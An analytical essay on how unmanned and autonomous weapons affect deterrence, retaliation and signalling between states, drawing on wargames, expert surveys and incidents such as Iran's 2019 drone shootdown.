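States seem to retaliate less for losing a drone than for losing a crewed aircraft. But they may retaliate more when a rival's AI-enabled weapon accidentally kills their people than when human operators do. In theory, unmanned forces make a state's threats more credible against a weak opponent, because fighting puts fewer of its own soldiers at risk, but they help much less against an opponent who can hit back hard. Most of the evidence concerns remotely piloted drones. An opponent may not be able to tell whether a person or a machine will decide when to shoot.

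### Who is in danger, and who decides?

Whether a weapon is unmanned is separate from whether it is autonomous. The pilot of an American Predator drone sits far away but still chooses whether to fire, while the crew of a warship can be in great danger even when its weapons fire automatically.

| | A person decides when to fire | A machine decides when to fire |
|---|---|---|
| People on board | Crewed fighter jet | Warship with automatic missile defence |
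| Nobody on board | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous drone |

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, distinguish automatic weapon systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system repeats pre-programmed actions within tight limits, such as shooting down missiles that approach a ship. An autonomous system would find and attack many kinds of target, including people, in places its makers couldn't fully predict. Altmann and Sauer admit the line is blurry, since some "automatic" systems already aim at the source of incoming fire.

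A single weapon can also switch from human control to autonomy in mid-flight. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that some of Ukraine's loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, strike without human approval in the last stage of their flight.

Writers often blur the distinctions between remotely controlled, automated and autonomous weapons. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, counts remotely controlled drones as "automated". In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019) support a point about autonomous weapons with the 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, in which no pilots died, although people controlled those drones.

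### Resolve or weakness?

A government that sends soldiers to a border shows that it will risk their lives. If it sends drones, it risks only money, so an opponent may conclude that it doesn't care much about the dispute. This argument applies equally to remotely piloted and autonomous drones, because neither puts the government's soldiers in danger.

One argument for the opposite view is that a machine won't lose its nerve, but this applies only if the machine makes the decision, and even then it depends on the settings. Altmann and Sauer note that advocates of autonomous weapons claim almost the reverse, that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation could wait before returning fire. An opponent who sees an unmanned boat can't tell whether its owner has set it to shoot at once or to absorb the first hit.

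The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* that drones may show resolve because they make threats cheap to carry out, so a country can afford to keep using them for years.

Sterbenz and Trager think the answer depends on how much damage the opponent can do. In their model, a state is willing to fight if pv − c is above zero, where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what it wants and c is the cost of war. It therefore fights only for prizes worth more than c/p. Suppose p is 0.8, a war costs a state 8 with crewed forces and 4 with unmanned ones, and a strong opponent can do a further 20 of damage to its cities. (A strong opponent would also lower p, but the example ignores this.)

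| Opponent | Forces | Cost of war | State will fight for a prize worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Crewed | 8 | 10 |
| Weak | Unmanned | 4 | 5 |
| Strong | Crewed | 28 | 35 |
| Strong | Unmanned | 24 | 30 |

The last column also shows how much a state must give up on a signal to rule out bluffing. A state that wouldn't fight a weak opponent with unmanned forces values the prize at 5 or less, so it would never give up more than 5 to win the prize peacefully. Any state that gives up more must be willing to fight. Switching to unmanned forces halves this threshold against the weak opponent, but lowers it only from 35 to 30 against the strong one. Moving a few drones to the border takes far less than 30, so it wouldn't rule out bluffing against the strong opponent. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect states facing an equal to keep using costly signals such as tripwire forces. They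 also expect a willingness to risk soldiers' lives to become a stronger signal as fewer wars require it.

The conclusion about weak opponents is less secure, because unmanned forces lower the cost of mobilising as well as the cost of war. Suppose mobilising had to cost more than 10 to show that a state was not bluffing, and unmanned forces lower that threshold to 5. Sending troops at a cost of 12 would have passed the old threshold, but sending drones at a cost of 2 falls short of the new one. Sending drones may still be convincing, because far more states would really fight when war costs so little, but it no longer screens out bluffers.

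Sterbenz and Trager accept that strong states will lose some of their old signals. A tripwire would look absurdly wasteful in a dispute that drones could settle. Private diplomacy is a poor substitute because it convinces people partly through the risks a state takes, and a very powerful state risks little. They expect such states to stake their reputations instead, which gives both sides a reason to fight when they would rather compromise. Strong states may also start more fights. In the table, disputes worth between 5 and 10 become worth a war only after the switch.

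The low cost of drones creates another problem for threats, because the target has to believe that giving way will make the attacks stop. If a drone campaign costs almost nothing, the attacker can easily continue it after the target complies. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) quotes an article by Grieco and Hutto that calls armed drones "poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism". Grieco and Hutto think drones are good at hurting terrorist groups but make it harder to give credible assurances of restraint.

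### Losing a drone

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested how people respond when an enemy destroys their aircraft. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams of American planners. Half had worked in air defence or drone operations. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two invented neighbouring countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage had fallen on Katunia's side of the border.

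Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same.

| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Would send forces to the wreckage | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Expressed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

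The teams that lost a drone preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. The sample was only seven teams, but all three that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance of all three being in the crewed group was 1 in 35.

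Players who had lost a drone joked about it. One suggested sending Katunia a bill, and another concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In the group that had lost a crew, an army colonel said "the gloves are off". But both groups mostly discussed consequences rather than expressing anger. Players who had lost a drone still worried that doing nothing would make the United States look weak and invite attacks on crewed aircraft. They thought a strike would do more harm than the loss of a drone justified, and nothing suggests that they saw Katunia as less hostile.

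The drone was also cheaper, at about $4 million compared with $17 million for the MC-12. This probably mattered little, because the teams that lost the MC-12 talked about its crew and never mentioned its cost. A 2019 case also suggests that the presence of a crew matters more than cost. After Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone, President Trump called off a planned strike and emphasised that "we had nobody in the drone".

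Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar incident. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers recovered the pilot alive, so deaths can't be the whole explanation. Officers may retaliate because the enemy was willing to kill a pilot, or they may regard an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself.

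All of these participants were American, and most were planners rather than politicians accountable to voters. They responded to a script, and no team played Katunia, so no opponent could misread a show of force or shoot back.

A tripwire force deters because its destruction would draw its owner into a war. If officers won't go to war over a Predator drone, as Lin-Greenberg's results suggest, a line of Predators along a border is a poor tripwire, and an enemy familiar with those results will know it.

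### Do drones invite attacks?

An enemy who expects little retaliation has less reason to leave drones alone. Lin-Greenberg reports finding this in another wargame, though he still thinks the muted responses help contain crises. The Forge disagrees and describes a moral hazard in which leaders take bigger risks when nobody on their own side, or nobody at all, is likely to die.

Both could be right. Suppose losing a drone is a fifth as likely to lead to military strikes as losing a crewed aircraft. If rivals shoot down drones five times as often, the expected number of strikes is the same for both. Lin-Greenberg's main experiment measures the response to each loss, so it can't show how many losses there will be.

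Real incidents fit his account of the responses fairly well. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But a government can ignore a lost drone partly because it can deny the drone was there, which is difficult when the enemy has captured a pilot.

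The Forge uses Iran's 2019 shootdown of an American drone as evidence of escalation, because the United States responded with cyberattacks on Iranian radar and missile batteries. Lin-Greenberg uses the same cyberattacks as evidence of restraint. The relevant comparison is with what Trump would have done if Iran had killed a crew, which he said would have made "a big, big difference".

The Forge's most worrying case is from February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew into Israel from Syria:

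1. Israel shot the drone down and bombed the airbase it had come from.
2. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli F-16s.
3. Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus.
4. Russia intervened, and the exchange died down.

The Forge argues that Iran would hardly have sent a crewed aircraft against Israel's air defences, so having a drone probably made the first step more likely. But the crisis grew because Israel retaliated against an armed intrusion and then again for the loss of a crewed jet, not because Iran had lost a drone.

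### When the machine does the killing

A drone's owner can treat its loss as a loss of property, which was the reason for restraint in Lin-Greenberg's wargames. That reason doesn't apply when the drone is the attacker. If it kills soldiers, their country has lost people, even though the drone had no crew.

Using AI may make an opponent more inclined to retaliate after an accident. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, surveyed American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes a similar pattern outside war, where people are less forgiving of machines than of humans after accidents, especially when somebody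 was hurt.

This is the opposite of the blame shifting in the Zurich experiment, where receivers could punish the delegate instead of the principal. Here the delegate was a missile, which nobody can punish. The experts may also have thought that a sailor's mistake can happen in any navy, but that a government that fields an unreliable weapon has made a decision about other people's lives. If so, "our system malfunctioned" would be a poor excuse, because the government would be admitting to the decision that people resent.

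These were accidents, so the survey can't show how people would judge a deliberate attack by an autonomous weapon. A target also might not believe that an attack was an accident. The Forge gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The United States called it a mistake, and Iran's leaders called it deliberate. The Forge blames the ship's automated Aegis system for misidentifying the airliner, but a human crew fired the missile despite conflicting data. The case shows how readily an enemy can see intent behind an error, but it doesn't show whether this is more likely when a machine makes the error.

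Newer experiments are mostly about other questions. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from February 2026, compares public support for using the weapons across several countries. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, presented at a conference in April 2026, examines how feeling threatened changes Americans' views about responsibility for civilian casualties in AI-enabled warfare. Neither puts participants in the position of a government deciding what an autonomous attack on its forces meant. A direct test would describe the same deadly attack to officials, varying only whether the weapon was human-operated, automatic or autonomous. The officials would then answer separate questions about whether the rival intended the attack, who was responsible and how to respond.

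### Turning up the autonomy

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports on a wargame in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems. The players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation.

The two findings are connected. Suppose each side has a patrol boat, and each captain needs five minutes to consult headquarters before firing. To look determined, both sides set their boats to return fire automatically. A stray shot now starts a battle instead of a tense radio conversation, and the battle may be over before either headquarters hears about it. Automatic fire is a convincing signal of determination because it removes the time for consultation, which is also why it is dangerous. Sterbenz and Trager compare such interactions to the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms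 reacting to one another caused an extreme swing in American share prices.

Backing down may also be harder when the opponent is a machine. RAND thinks machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, particularly attempts to de-escalate. A captain who turns his boat away to show that he is giving in gains nothing if the other boat's software classifies the turn as an attack run.

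RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than unmanned ones, but that replacing crewed systems with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. These conclusions are in some tension, but both could be true if, for example, an ally cares mainly about whether help will arrive, while an enemy cares about whether an attack would kill Americans.

One wargame can show that something is possible, but not how likely it is. These players might have escalated unintentionally with slower systems too. To find out, RAND would have to run the same crisis many times and change only the systems' speed, much as Lin-Greenberg changed only the aircraft. Lin-Greenberg also notes that players may take more risks than real commanders because time is short and nobody gets hurt. RAND's players meant their autonomy settings as signals, but their opponents may not have read them that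 way.

### What can an opponent see?

An opponent can photograph drones, count them on a runway and watch where they go, but still not know whether a person or software decides when they fire. Altmann and Sauer explain that autonomy depends on software, so an engineer could make a remotely controlled combat drone autonomous without changing its shape. Participants in the nuclear surveys had official confirmation, but a captain facing an unfamiliar drone boat would have to guess whether a person controlled its weapons.

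Radio traffic can help show whether a drone is autonomous, because a remotely piloted one needs a link to its pilot. Suppose the captain initially thinks the boat is equally likely to be autonomous or remotely controlled. He expects to detect no signals from 90% of autonomous boats and from 30% of remotely controlled ones, whose owners can hide the link. If he detects none, the probability that the boat is autonomous rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. But if the other side learns to hide its links so well that he also detects no signals from 90% of remotely controlled boats, the probability stays at 50%. Detecting a signal isn't conclusive either, since an autonomous boat might be sending pictures home.

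Reaction time is a better clue, but opponents usually see it too late. If a boat returns fire within a tenth of a second, no person approved that particular shot, but a boat that takes a minute might have a careful human operator or a programmed delay.

Even a captain who knew the other side's autonomy setting would have to work out why it had chosen that setting. The other side might be showing resolve, expecting him to jam its radio links, or just trying to shoot faster. A commander who increases autonomy for tactical reasons may therefore threaten an opponent by accident. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, saying in 2016 that the United States might have to reconsider its limits on delegating lethal decisions if a competitor was more willing to delegate them.

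Official statements can support opposing readings of the same drone. Britain's Ministry of Defence described its experimental Taranis drone as "fully autonomous", with "almost no need for operator input", but also said that its weapons would always be under human control. Both statements may be accurate, since a drone can fly itself while people control its weapons. A rival could take the first statement as a warning and the second as reassurance, or disbelieve either one.

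To make a threat binding, a state has to convince the opponent that its autonomous weapon has no hidden override, and a demonstration can't prove that. Removing the weapon's radio receiver would be more convincing if the opponent could inspect the weapon and be sure that nobody would put the receiver back, but few militaries would allow such an inspection.

A state that wants to calm a crisis has to show that a person was in control. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI systems can keep detailed records of the information they considered and the options they rejected. After an accident, a government could release such a record to show that an officer had approved the shot, or that the software had made a mistake nobody intended. But the government owns the record and could edit it. To prevent this, the weapon would have to send the record, as it was being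 made, to a place where the government couldn't alter it, such as a sealed recorder held by a neutral country. Even then, the record might expose military secrets.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests a more modest step, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement based on the Cold War agreement that American and Soviet navies used to manage encounters at sea. It would give rivals a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning systems they deploy. The captain could then know what kind of boat he was facing, but he would still have to rely on the other side's word for how it was currently configured.
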